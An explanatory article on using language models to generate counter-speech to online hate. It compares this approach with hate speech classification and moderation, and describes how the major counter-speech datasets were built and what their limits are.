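# Counter-speech generation with language models as an alternative to hate speech classification

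## What is counter-speech, and whom is it meant to reach?

Counter-speech is a direct reply that tries to undermine hateful or harmful speech. For example, if someone posts that a certain religion breeds criminals, someone else might reply with crime figures, a joke, or a kind word for the people under attack. The hateful post stays up, whereas the usual remedy on social media is to find such posts and delete them. Since about 2019, researchers have trained computer models to write the replies, because there is far more hate online than volunteers can answer.

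International human rights law does not define hate speech. The term usually means communication that attacks people because of a group they belong to, or that the attacker thinks they belong to, but its use varies by country, platform and study. The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech*, a handbook for volunteers, does not count a child telling her mother "I hate you" as hate speech, because the child is angry at her mother as an individual and not as a member of a group. Much hate speech is legal.

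People also disagree about what counts as counter-speech. The Dangerous Speech Project, an American non-profit research group, requires it to be a direct response, such as a reply under a particular misogynist post. The group would call a feminist essay against misogyny in general a counter-narrative. Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, found that technical papers use the two terms interchangeably and that the most common definition requires the reply to be non-aggressive. But when Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018), in *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, collected 6,898 user comments that opposed the hatred in YouTube videos, their annotators marked 2,741 of them, about 40%, as hostile.

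### One post, three audiences

Suppose a local newspaper reports that the town will open a reception centre, and a reader comments, "Let's be honest, refugees only come here for the benefits." The comment contains no slur or threat, and a platform might well leave it up, but it attributes one shabby motive to all refugees. The person who wrote it is the poster, refugees are the target whether or not any of them see it, and everyone else who reads the thread is a bystander.

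A reply can be meant for the poster, the target or bystanders, and *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes what the writer hopes to achieve with each. The writer hopes to change the poster's mind, or at least to end posts of this kind. For the target, the reply is meant to offer comfort by showing refugees that they are not alone and that many people disagree with the poster. With bystanders, the writer wants to stop the claim from spreading and to encourage others to object, which also shows what the community will and won't accept.

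*Counterspeech*, a review of the research (Buerger, 2024), reports that most of the counter-speakers whom the Dangerous Speech Project interviewed did not mainly aim to influence the poster they were replying to. Far more often, they wanted to influence the audience. Many have in mind the "movable middle", readers without firm views who might still be persuaded either way.

### The eight strategies

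The standard list of what such replies do comes from the Dangerous Speech Project's *Counterspeech on Twitter* (2016), a field study by Susan Benesch and colleagues. It has eight entries:

1. Presenting facts to correct a false statement or a misperception.
2. Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction. One YouTube commenter answered a preacher who condemned gay people on biblical grounds with a list of the biblical rules the preacher ignored, from eating shrimp to wearing mixed fabrics.
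3. Warning of consequences, which may be online (a suspended account) or offline (an employer who reads the post).
4. Affiliation, meaning a claim to common ground. The writer can share it with the poster ("I am also a conservative, but…") or with the target.
5. Denouncing the post as hateful or racist.
6. Humour and sarcasm. In 2015 internet users gave the fighters in ISIS pictures the heads of rubber ducks.
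7. Tone, which runs from gentle to hostile.
8. Images and other media. When a hashtag calling for the killing of Muslims trended in January 2015, one user answered it with a picture of the likenesses between religious traditions, and more than 10,000 people passed it on.

Later researchers have shortened and extended the list. Mathew and colleagues dropped images and split tone into "positive" and "hostile", reasoning that a hostile reply may get a post deleted but is unlikely to calm anyone down. Bonaldi and colleagues count only seven strategies in the original, leaving out images. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Bavarian research institute bidt, sorts replies into five broader groups, based on empathy, reason, norms, sanctions and support. Two of these, norms (reminders of how people ought to talk to each other) and support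 (open encouragement for the target), have no separate entry among the original eight.

The evidence for the list has limits. *Vectors for Counterspeech on Twitter* (Wright, Ruths and colleagues, 2017) describes how the same team gathered its cases. They looked for what they called "golden conversations", in which someone replied to a hateful tweet and the first user then apologised, recanted or deleted something. They found most of the cases they reported in news stories and other literature. This is a reasonable way to learn what people try and what can work, but it doesn't show how often the same strategies fail.

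A factual reply to the refugee comment might read: "To get refugee status, you have to show a well-founded fear of persecution at home. Wanting benefits doesn't qualify you. Most of the world's refugees stay in a country next to the one they fled."

An empathetic reply would instead read, "I get the worry about money. Rents here are brutal, and it's hard to watch someone else get help. But if you had to leave your home with one bag and two kids, I doubt you'd be comparing benefit rates."

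Counter-speech can also be a warning, such as "This is a public page and your full name is on it. Your boss can read this, and so can neighbours who came here as refugees."

The warning strategy needs the most care. Chung and colleagues illustrate it with "Police will knock on your door," a reply to an anti-immigrant post. The same reply to the person who wrote the benefits comment would probably be false, and it would sound like a threat.

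### When the aims conflict

Making a counter-speech reply more effective with one audience often makes it less effective with another.

*Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a practical guide by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues from the same Twitter project, advises against fact-checking as a way to sway the poster. People with entrenched views tend to fit new facts to the conclusion they already hold, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. An uninformed bystander may still learn something from the facts, though Benesch and colleagues add that this is difficult to prove. So a person would include the point about refugee status when writing for the rest of the thread but not when writing for the poster.

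The empathetic reply begins by acknowledging the poster's grievance. This may keep the poster talking, but a refugee reading the thread first sees sympathy for the person who insulted them. To support targets, Chung and colleagues suggest denouncing the hate and speaking well of the targeted group. Denunciation can also work on posters. Benesch and colleagues saw people who did not think of themselves as racist quickly change a tweet after others called it racist. They also saw insults and aggression harden posters' views, escalate the exchange and discourage other users from joining in.

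Warnings can change what a poster does without changing what they think. Students at the University of Illinois attacked their chancellor in racist and misogynist tweets after she declined to grant a snow day. Alumni pointed out that employers could read the hashtag, and many of the students deleted their tweets, but nobody knows whether any of them changed their minds. A warning that serves as a reminder when one person sends it becomes mob pressure when a thousand do. Wright and colleagues describe crowds who demanded that employers fire people over their posts, often successfully. The researchers suspect that this treatment changes what people post while hardening what they believe.

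Wright and colleagues think people may be less guarded in private, but bystanders can't learn from a private reply. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a small American congregation notorious for its hatred of gay people, and opened a Twitter account to spread its message. Strangers argued with her, joked with her and suggested music she might like, partly in private messages, and she eventually left the church.

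Benesch and colleagues count counter-speech as successful if it has a favourable effect on either the person who posted the hateful message or the norms of the audience. They concentrated on the poster, partly because an apology or a deleted tweet is easier to observe, but they say that effects on the audience may well be larger and more common.

### From a court opinion to #iamhere

In 1927 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that, where there is time for discussion to expose a falsehood, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". American lawyers call this principle the counterspeech doctrine. It concerns what governments should do, and Brandeis offered no data to show that more speech works. Buerger criticises social media executives for the same lack of evidence, including Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg, who in 2016 called counter-speech by far the best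 answer to hate.

Campaigners took up counter-speech in the 2010s, some to compete with extremist recruiters. The Council of Europe backed a youth campaign, the No Hate Speech Movement. An American NGO made *Average Mohamed*, a cartoon series in which a Somali immigrant challenges the promises of the Islamic State. In Brazil, the women's rights organisation Criola put racist comments about a Black television presenter on billboards in the neighbourhoods they were posted from. Strictly speaking, the cartoons are counter-narrative because they don't respond to a particular post.

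Some volunteers reply to individual hateful posts, which is close to what language models now imitate. The best-known group is #iamhere, which the Swedish journalist Mina Dennert founded in 2016 as #jagärhär after noticing a surge of xenophobia online. According to The Future of Free Speech, the network has more than 150,000 members and is active in 17 countries. Members look for hateful comments under news articles on Facebook and pass them to administrators, who choose a few for the whole group to answer. Members then write respectful, fact-based comments in those threads and "like" each other's. Facebook ranks comments partly by likes and replies, so the group's comments rise to the top and the hateful ones sink to where few people scroll. Because the method depends as much on where comments appear as on how persuasive they are, a single well-written reply from a person or a language model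 would not reproduce it.

### How few people reply

Groups like this are unusual. *Too civil to care* (Obermaier, Schmid and Rieger, 2023) cites a German study in which only 25% of the people who had seen hate speech online had also intervened. Intervening can mean more than writing a reply, so the share who replied may be smaller still. The paper also points out that silence is harmful because targets tend to take it for agreement.

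Bystanders can drop out at several points, because they have to notice the post, recognise it as hateful, decide that it is their business, find the words, and then put up with any replies. Buerger describes an experiment with 304 participants in which people were less inclined to step in when many others had already seen the post. The severity of the hate made no apparent difference. In a survey of 576 members of #ichbinhier, the German branch of #iamhere, those who trusted their own ability to write a comment were more willing to write one. Software might lower this barrier by drafting the comment.

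### Classifiers, language models, prompts and fine-tuning

The software that platforms already use against hate mostly classifies posts rather than replying to them. A classifier is a model that gives a post a label, such as "hateful" or "not hateful", or a score. Developers train it on posts that people have labelled by hand, adjusting it until its labels match theirs as often as possible, and then test it on labelled posts they had set aside. It might give the refugee comment 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform decides what score is high enough for removal, and some posts will be wrongly removed or wrongly left up.

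Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next word from the words before it. By repeating this prediction, the model can write a sentence or an essay. ChatGPT runs on models of this kind. A language model used to write counter-speech is called a generator.

Prompting and fine-tuning are two common ways to get a language model to write replies. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to work from, for instance "Write a polite two-sentence reply to this comment, without insulting its author", followed by the comment about refugees. Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. Developers train an existing model further on examples of the task, in this case hundreds or thousands of hateful posts, each paired with a reply that a person has written or approved.

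## Can writing replies replace classifying hate speech?

Researchers often present counter-speech as a substitute for deleting posts. Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, call it "an alternative to content removal". A reply can replace deletion but not detection, because a system that answers hate speech automatically still has to find it first.

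### From score to decision

A platform acts on comments that score above a threshold. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), an audit of moderation systems, set the threshold at 0.7 for Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, and at 0.5 for ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model. If either system gave the comment about refugees and benefits a 0.4, the comment would stay up.

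When a post scores above the threshold, a platform can delete it, demote it (leave it up but show it to fewer people) or pass it to a human moderator. Platforms with moderators can also triage posts without a fixed threshold. They sort the posts by score, and moderators read from the highest score down until they run out of time.

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective API, and platforms are turning to language models. A platform writes its policy in ordinary sentences and gives it to the model along with the post. ShieldGemma, for example, then scores the post by computing the probability that "Yes" is the answer to whether it breaks the policy. In principle, a platform can change its rules by rewriting a paragraph instead of labelling thousands of new posts.

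### Where classifiers go wrong

In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually realistic test, starting from every public tweet in one 24-hour period in September 2022. They paid native speakers to label 540,000 of these tweets. Across the eight languages they studied, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

No threshold gave both high precision (most flagged tweets are hateful) and high recall (most hateful tweets are flagged). GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model released long after the tweets were posted, reached high recall only by flagging many tweets that weren't hateful. OpenAI's newer, stronger models may do better. But some of the difficulty is in the category itself, since even trained annotators using Twitter's written policy agreed with each other only moderately.

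Many of the false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group. Such tweets made up 38% of the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores. Other false alarms quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it.

Hate without slurs leads classifiers to make the opposite mistake. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all five let too much implicit hate through, especially against LGBTQ people. An example of implicit hate from a standard test set is a sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, without naming a race or using a rude word.

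*Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection from 2017 to 2025. Only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate, and only 35.7% fully reported any analysis of fairness or bias, although studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to report one as earlier studies. These percentages describe what the studies covered and don't measure how often classifiers fail.

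Classification errors raise a fairness concern because they affect some groups more than others. The commercial services often treated the name of a group, such as "black", as a sign of hate, so they flagged too many harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. Hartmann and colleagues also cite earlier work in which features of African-American English correlated more strongly with hate labels than features of white American English did. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) reports that systems built for a single language often miss culturally specific hate in other languages and in posts that mix languages.

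Rewriting the policy may not fix this. Chance and Chang took 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled each use as reclaimed (a group using the word for itself, with pride or affection) or derogatory. The researchers gave the posts to eight language models and moderation systems, and to Perspective API. Agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. When the researchers added a line to ShieldGemma's policy allowing reclaimed slurs, its scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory uses. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are about two years old, so newer ones may do better.

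Removal may also move hate instead of reducing it, since a banned user can open an account on a site with looser rules. Obermaier and colleagues report that hateful comments are more common on lightly moderated services such as Telegram and 4chan. That could be because hateful users moved there, or because moderators there delete fewer comments.

Most hate speech stays online, despite worries about over-removal. Tonneau and colleagues rechecked the tweets in their dataset after five months and found 80% of the hateful ones still online. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to have disappeared than other tweets. Company statistics can obscure this. AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*, a think-tank paper, quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Congress in March 2021 that AI did more than 95% of Facebook's hate speech removals. According to leaked documents that Tonneau and colleagues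 cite, Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content that year. Both figures can be true, because the 95% is AI's share of the content Facebook removed, not of all hateful content.

### The case for replying

If a reply turns out to be a mistake, people can still read the post and make up their own minds. This is why Obermaier and colleagues describe counter-speech as not interfering with freedom of expression.

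Replies also suit what they call "awful but lawful" content, which the law barely covers, because nobody has to decide that a comment broke a rule before answering it. The refugee comment is probably an example. A platform could ban such comments under its own terms, but deleting every unkind generalisation about a group would also delete a lot of ordinary political argument.

A reply can also explain what is wrong with a comment. For example, a reply to a false claim about refugees can explain how refugee status works. When a comment is removed instead, its writer may learn only that it broke the rules, and other readers may not notice that it was ever there.

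These are advantages over deletion, but Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms can also demote hateful posts, which leaves them up but limits how many people see them. They also reject the idea that moderation has failed for technical reasons. The classifiers they tested were bad at deciding whether a tweet was hateful but ranked tweets fairly well, with about half of all hateful tweets landing in the top 3.2% of scores. In their simulation, moderators who worked down a ranked list could have prevented 80% of exposure to English-language hate for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. With the staffing Twitter reported in 2023, they would have prevented about a quarter of exposure, on average across six languages. A platform that replaced its moderators with reply bots because "moderation doesn't work" would be abandoning moderation without ever having funded it adequately.

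### Is detection what anyone asked for?

Parker and Ruths (2023), in *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, make a different case against the focus on classifiers. Both are computer scientists at McGill University who had worked on detection. They searched the main computer science databases for papers on hate speech or offensive language and found that almost 90% were only about detecting it.

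They complain that flagging a post leaves most of the hard decisions unmade. Even with a more accurate classifier, someone has to decide whether to delete the post at once or pay moderators to check it, and whether the poster can appeal. Someone also has to keep the system up to date as people's idea of hate speech changes.

Parker and Ruths read 35 English-language texts by governments, non-profits and platforms to find out what others wanted. They noted whom each text cast as villain, victim, detector, responder and "governor" (whoever makes the rules). Governments and platforms each wanted to be the governor. The non-profits' villains were mostly governments and platforms, which they accused of surveillance or censorship, and less often the people who post hate. Parker and Ruths found virtually no discussion of automated detection outside computer science.

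This is good evidence about computer scientists but weaker evidence about everyone else. An organisation may leave a tool out of its documents because it doesn't want the tool or because it takes it for granted, and Parker and Ruths noticed that many texts seemed to assume detection was easy. Policy documents are also a poor guide to what volunteers or targets of hate speech need. Still, other researchers have taken up the criticism. *What is the social benefit of hate speech detection research?* (2024), a systematic review, backs Parker and Ruths' call to treat hate speech as a problem to solve together with others rather than as a contest between methods.

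Building generators instead of classifiers doesn't answer the complaint. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 computer science papers on counter-speech and found that recent work tends to reuse a few old datasets, often without any input from affected communities. Parker and Ruths also still see a role for detection. They recommend, for example, a project in which computer scientists and a non-profit would detect hate in a particular community so they can answer it with effective counter-speech.

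### Someone still has to choose the posts

Any fully automatic reply system has to classify posts. If a developer gives a language model every new post and tells it to reply only to the hateful ones, the model is classifying, even if it never outputs a score. Researchers who test automatic replies have also used classifiers to select posts and measure outcomes.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 (1%) are hateful. Its classifier catches 90% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags only 5% of the rest. A generator that answers every flagged post sends 9,000 replies to hateful posts and 49,500 to the other 990,000 posts. Only about 15% of its 58,500 replies go to hateful posts.

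Harmless posts outnumber hateful ones 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on harmless posts produces many mistaken replies. If the platform raised its threshold, it might wrongly flag only 0.5% of harmless posts but catch only half of the hateful ones. Out of a million posts, it would then reply to 5,000 hateful posts and 4,950 harmless ones, and leave 5,000 hateful posts unanswered.

Real conditions can be worse. At the 0.29% rate of hate that Tonneau and colleagues measured, about 5% of the original classifier's replies would go to hateful tweets. Their ranking results lead to a similar figure. A bot that answered the top-scoring 3.2% of a million tweets would send 32,000 replies. Roughly 1,450 of them would go to hateful tweets, and the bot would still miss half the hate.

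Replies are much more likely to be deserved where hate is common. If 20% of the comments under an article about refugees are hateful, about 82% of the replies triggered by the same classifier would be deserved. A platform or volunteer group could reasonably run such a system on a few bad threads, but not across a whole site, where hate is rarer and a much larger share of the replies would be undeserved.

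### A wrong rebuke or a wrong removal

The same arithmetic applies to automatic deletion, so it matters which mistake does more harm. A mistaken deletion removes what the person wanted to say, and they may lose their account after repeated flags. But the deletion is fairly inconspicuous, and the platform can restore the post on appeal. A mistaken rebuke leaves the post up but accuses its writer in front of friends, colleagues and strangers. Even if the platform later deletes the rebuke, people will already have read it.

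Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services wrongly flag both reclaimed slurs and counter-speech. A generator that relied on those services would scold some of the people it was supposed to support. It might tell a gay man who jokingly calls a friend by a reclaimed slur that such words hurt gay people, or lecture a woman about racism when she quotes a racist remark to condemn it.

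The harm a mistaken reply does depends largely on its content. Facts about refugee status under a harmless post about refugees would just be odd. Calling someone racist, or warning them that their boss can see the post, is an accusation, and other users may join in. A mild reply sent by mistake probably does less harm than a mistaken deletion, but a mistaken accusation could easily do more. Mistakes also make the correct replies less effective, because people who see a bot get it wrong most of the time will presumably stop reading its replies.

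### Letting people choose, or asking a question

The simplest way to avoid needing an automatic classifier is to let people pick the posts. A volunteer who asks a language model to draft a reply to a hateful comment has already classified it. The #iamhere groups already pick comments this way, without any software. But somebody still has to read the hate, which is slow and unpleasant, and avoiding that was part of the reason for automating the job.

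Triage would reduce how much people have to read. Tonneau and colleagues found that two-thirds of hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and that about 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement. A reply meant for bystanders has no use on a tweet that has none, and might even draw attention to it, so people could concentrate on the hateful tweets that are spreading. The researchers estimated about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in their eight languages, so 11% would still be roughly 25,000 a day.

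A model could also ask a question when it is unsure. "What makes you think they come for the benefits?" is a fair response to the refugee comment whether its writer is hostile or misinformed. Someone who meant no harm can then explain themselves without having been called a bigot.

Asking users what they meant when the model is uncertain works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes. Chance and Chang gave their models the same posts three times and got almost the same reasons each time, even though the models' labels matched the community's little better than random guessing would. Checking whether a model changes its answer when asked again would therefore reveal little about whether the answer is wrong. Questions can also sound like accusations. If an official-looking account keeps asking Black users what they meant by a word, they will reasonably take it as suspicion, however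 polite the wording.

### What a reply cannot do

The law requires platforms to take some posts down, and replying to those posts does not meet that requirement. Obermaier and colleagues explain that lawyers assume the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to delete obviously illegal posts that users report, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly. Under the EU's rules on terrorist content, a platform has one hour to remove a post after a national authority issues a removal order. In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover for systematically failing to remove illegal content.

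Legal duties don't guarantee removal either. When Tonneau and colleagues collected their tweets, platforms faced fines of up to €50 million under a German law, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in languages without a comparable law. The researchers suggest that this may be because platforms were fined for failures in reporting and procedure, not for failing to remove content. This is an argument for better enforcement, which a reply bot would not provide.

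Threats also need more than a reply. One of the tweets still online after five months called Muslims pigs and urged people to hunt them. A reply could show Muslim readers that others were appalled, but it would leave the call to violence online and would not establish whether the writer meant it.

A leaked private photograph does harm when people see it. A kind reply doesn't remove the photograph, and on a site that promotes posts with many replies, it may lead more people to see it.

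## Where do the example replies come from?

A fine-tuned generator learns what a good reply is from example pairs of hateful posts and replies. If the people who wrote the replies mostly asked posters for evidence, the model's replies will mostly be requests for evidence too. Today's language models can generate replies to hateful posts without this training, but researchers still use the pairs to test them.

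Researchers have collected real replies from social media, paid online workers and asked NGO staff to write new ones, and had a model write drafts for people to correct. None of these methods produces a large number of replies that are all polite, varied, well informed and written in response to real posts.

### Collecting real replies

Social media is the easiest source, and its replies are realistic. But developers don't want a model to imitate many of them, such as the hostile YouTube comments that Mathew and colleagues found. In *CONAN*, Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2019) rejected real replies partly for this reason, and their examples of what to avoid include one that calls the poster a "stupid backwards thinking idiot".

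They also criticised a 2018 collection of tweets and replies. Its makers had searched for tweets of the form "I hate" followed by the name of a group, which leaves out most of the ways people express hate. For copyright reasons, researchers usually share tweet IDs instead of the text, so a pair is lost when someone deletes either tweet. More than 60% of the pairs in that collection soon disappeared.

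Real replies from trained NGO staff would be better examples, but publishing them could endanger the staff. Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* that these staff usually work undercover. Anyone could search for the text of a published reply and find the account that posted it.

### Paying online workers

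For *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) used real posts but paid people to write new replies. They took conversations from ten Reddit forums known for toxic comments and from Gab, a social network that attracted many people banned from Twitter. They searched for hateful keywords and rebuilt the conversation around each match.

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the hateful posts in each conversation and wrote a reply of up to 140 characters. Three workers saw each conversation, and the researchers kept a worker's reply only if that worker agreed with the majority about which posts were hateful. 926 workers wrote 41,730 replies to about 15,000 conversations, all in English.

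The replies are civil but don't vary much. Although the instructions ruled out replies as general as "Please do not say that", removing duplicates left only 29,388 replies. A common approach was to name the offensive word and ask the poster to stop using it, as in "The C word and language attacking gender is unacceptable." That approach wouldn't help with the comment about refugees and benefits, which contains no offensive word and which a keyword search would probably have missed.

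Models trained on these replies showed the same pattern. One answered a comment containing a racial slur by saying that "the r-word" insults people with mental disabilities. Insults about disability were the most common kind in the data, and Qian and colleagues suspect that this is why the model kept mentioning them.

### Asking NGO staff

For CONAN, Chung and colleagues worked with Stop Hate UK, the Collective Against Islamophobia in France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. Trainers at these NGOs wrote about 50 short anti-Muslim posts in each language. Operators, the staff and volunteers who answer hate for the NGOs, then gathered in a room and wrote up to five replies to each post. Some operators also made up hateful posts to answer.

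A reply took about eight minutes to write. Sessions lasted three hours, because a trial had shown that people were too tired to write good replies after that. At least 111 operators took part, and more than 500 hours of work produced 4,078 pairs: 1,288 in English, 1,719 in French and 1,071 in Italian.

Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity report that CONAN has 15,024 pairs, but most of these reuse an operator's reply. Three hired annotators paraphrased every hateful post twice, attached the original replies to the paraphrases, and translated the French and Italian pairs into English. Before paraphrasing, the three languages had only 248 different hateful posts in total. The 50 French posts average 34 replies each.

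The operators knew the arguments they were answering. When a French post claimed that the veil was contrary to secularism, one of them replied that secularism lets every citizen practise their religion freely. The NGOs' guidelines told operators to use credible evidence, avoid abuse and be careful with sarcasm, and the replies follow them closely. Facts were the most common strategy in all three languages. Hostile replies rounded to 0%, and warnings of consequences made up no more than 1% in any language. CONAN therefore gives a model many polite corrections to learn from, but almost no examples of a good warning.

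Who writes the replies may matter even when everyone follows the same guidelines. Chung and colleagues showed three annotators 230 pairs by four men and four women of similar age. The annotators said they would use 47% of the replies written by someone of their own gender and 32% of the others. With so few writers and annotators, the difference could reflect individual taste rather than gender.

### Letting a model write the first draft

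Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, wanted more pairs from less of the NGOs' time. They built Multi-Target CONAN, an English dataset, by repeating a loop:

1. Twenty experts from two NGOs spent about a month writing 880 "seed" pairs about nine groups, including Jews, migrants, disabled people and Romani people.
2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on these pairs. GPT-2 then generated new pairs, inventing both the hateful post and the reply.
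3. Three student interns reviewed the drafts after two weeks of training, which included reading every seed pair. They approved, edited or discarded each pair, checked any facts in the reply and recorded which group the post attacked.
4. The researchers added the accepted pairs to the training data, fine-tuned GPT-2 again from scratch on everything collected so far, and went back to step 2.

Some edits changed only a few words but mattered a lot. In one draft, GPT-2 answered the claim that Jews were behind the 9/11 attacks by saying that Muslims had committed them. The reviewer changed "Muslims" to "al Qaeda extremists". Without that edit, models would have been trained on a reply that defended one group by blaming another.

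The researchers ran the loop four times, which brought the total to 3,000 pairs. Between the first round and the fourth, the share of drafts the interns discarded fell from 63% to 39%, and the share they approved unchanged rose from 1.5% to 11%. The drafts they edited also needed less work.

But the drafts became more alike over the four rounds. A measure of repeated phrases more than doubled, and the drafts that passed unchanged were often short stock answers such as "It's unfair to say this about an entire religion." More than half of the pairs in the fourth round were about Muslims, while Jews, migrants and disabled people appeared less and less. This is probably to be expected when a model trains on its own approved output, because whatever is already common becomes more common.

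Fanton and colleagues then tried four variations, each starting from the 3,000 pairs and adding 500 more. In one they told GPT-2 which group the post should attack, and in another they supplied hateful statements from a different dataset. In a third they first trained GPT-2 on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debating website, and then on the hateful posts and replies. The last variation combined all three. Every variation made the mix of groups more even and the wording less repetitive, although only 3% to 6% of drafts now passed unchanged. The finished dataset has 5,003 pairs, from 1,335 about Muslims down to 220 about disabled people.

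The Kialo experiment also showed why the NGO examples were needed. A version of GPT-2 trained only on debating arguments answered a call to kill all Jews by suggesting alternatives, such as converting them to Buddhism. This reply argues against the post but keeps the premise that the world should have no Jews.

### Adding facts, conversations and strategies

GPT-2 also made up facts. In one reply it put the number of Muslims in the UK at nearly 17 million, when the official figure was just over 3 million. In *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech*, Chung, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2021) tried to prevent this by giving the model relevant sentences from news articles and Wikipedia. They needed examples that paired each reply with the information behind it, but tracking what NGO operators looked up as they wrote could have taken months. So they took finished replies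 from CONAN and searched for sentences that used similar words. The people who wrote the replies had never seen these sentences, and the sentences might not support the replies.

To test their models, the researchers had one expert write replies using sentences they supplied. The expert answered 50 anti-Muslim posts from CONAN and 144 new posts attacking women, Jews, gay people and racial minorities. This set of 194 is much smaller, but its replies are actually based on the information that comes with them.

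All of these NGO-based datasets contain single replies, whereas real arguments often go on for several turns. For DialoCONAN, Bonaldi and colleagues asked two NGO operators with more than ten years' experience to write 222 conversations between a hateful user and an operator. The operators found it frustrating to keep writing the same hateful content. The researchers expanded the set to 3,059 English conversations by stringing together pairs from Multi-Target CONAN, paraphrasing replies and having models write whole conversations. Interns then edited all of the results. The strung-together conversations were the easiest to fix, with 12% of their turns deleted, compared with 41% in the conversations that models had written. The operator always has the last word in DialoCONAN, partly to make the data harder to misuse, but this is unlikely to be true of arguments with real posters.

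For *Counterspeeches up my sleeve!* (2023), Gupta, Desai and colleagues wanted several kinds of reply to the same post. Three specialists in language technology and social media took 3,583 posts from Multi-Target CONAN, labelled the existing replies by strategy and wrote new ones. The resulting dataset, IntentCONAN, has 6,831 replies that inform, question, denounce, joke or take a positive tone. One joking reply, to a post blaming Jews for 9/11, suggests that the poster must also believe in lizard people. More than half of the posts still have only one reply. A successor, described in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), has 13,952 replies to 3,488 posts, an average of four each, but leaves out humour.

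### Languages other than English

Translating an English dataset is much cheaper than finding NGO operators in another country, but counter-speech doesn't always translate well. Bonaldi and colleagues point out that people in many countries say migrants steal jobs, but the laws and statistics needed to rebut the claim differ from place to place. A reply about British benefit rules would be useless under an Italian newspaper's post, even if it were translated perfectly.

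Translation quality also matters. *Basque and Spanish Counter Narrative Generation* (2024) introduced CONAN-EUS, a dataset for which professionals corrected machine translations of CONAN. A model trained on the corrected text wrote much better replies than one trained on the raw machine translation. Adding data in other languages improved the results for Spanish but worsened them for Basque, which is unrelated to any other living language.

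The 2025 dataset ML-MTCONAN-KN has 2,384 entries in Basque, English, Italian and Spanish, according to Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, which works out at 596 per language. Each entry contains a hateful post, a reply and relevant background information. Dinkar and colleagues record that translators edited machine-translated text for the dataset, and they list no NGO involvement.

A few datasets were originally written in languages other than English. Dinkar and colleagues mention one from 2024 for which native speakers wrote replies in Bengali and Hindi. The *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* include a Chinese dataset whose creators call it the first in an East Asian language. They also found a lack of properly labelled, openly available Chinese hate speech to write replies to.

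### Invented posts and old facts

Of the main datasets, only the Reddit and Gab one pairs replies with posts that researchers took directly from social media. In most of the others, NGO staff or a language model invented the hateful posts. Bonaldi and colleagues kept the hate in DialoCONAN simple and stereotyped to limit misuse.

Most of these posts are blunt. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 496 posts from ML-MTCONAN-KN in each of three languages. Among the English posts that contained a stereotype, they judged 434 openly hateful and only 41 implicitly hateful. The refugee comment, the kind of post where a reply is most useful, would belong to the smaller group. Annotators judged 167 of the Spanish translations of the same posts implicitly hateful, so either the translation softened the posts or the Spanish speakers applied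 a different standard.

ML-MTCONAN-KN has new labels, but its posts come from a 2021 dataset. The Gab posts are from October 2018, so none of them blames Asian people for Covid-19. By 2020, other researchers were studying tweets that did.

Replies can become outdated even when the hatred stays the same. A reply in Multi-Target CONAN says that hate crimes against queer people have "almost doubled since 2014", and a model trained on it may repeat this long after the figures have changed. The news archive that Chung and colleagues searched for facts ends in 2017. Developers can replace an archive fairly easily, but to correct old figures in thousands of replies, they have to check each one.

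### Test replies the model may have seen

To find out whether a model can write a good reply, researchers need to test it on posts and replies that were not in its training data. Otherwise it may repeat a reply from that data, a problem called contamination.

CONAN and its successors have been free to download for years, so companies may have included them in the training data for their language models. Dinkar and colleagues warn that this may affect tests of recent models, though they call the concern speculative. Outsiders can't easily check it when a company doesn't publish its training data.

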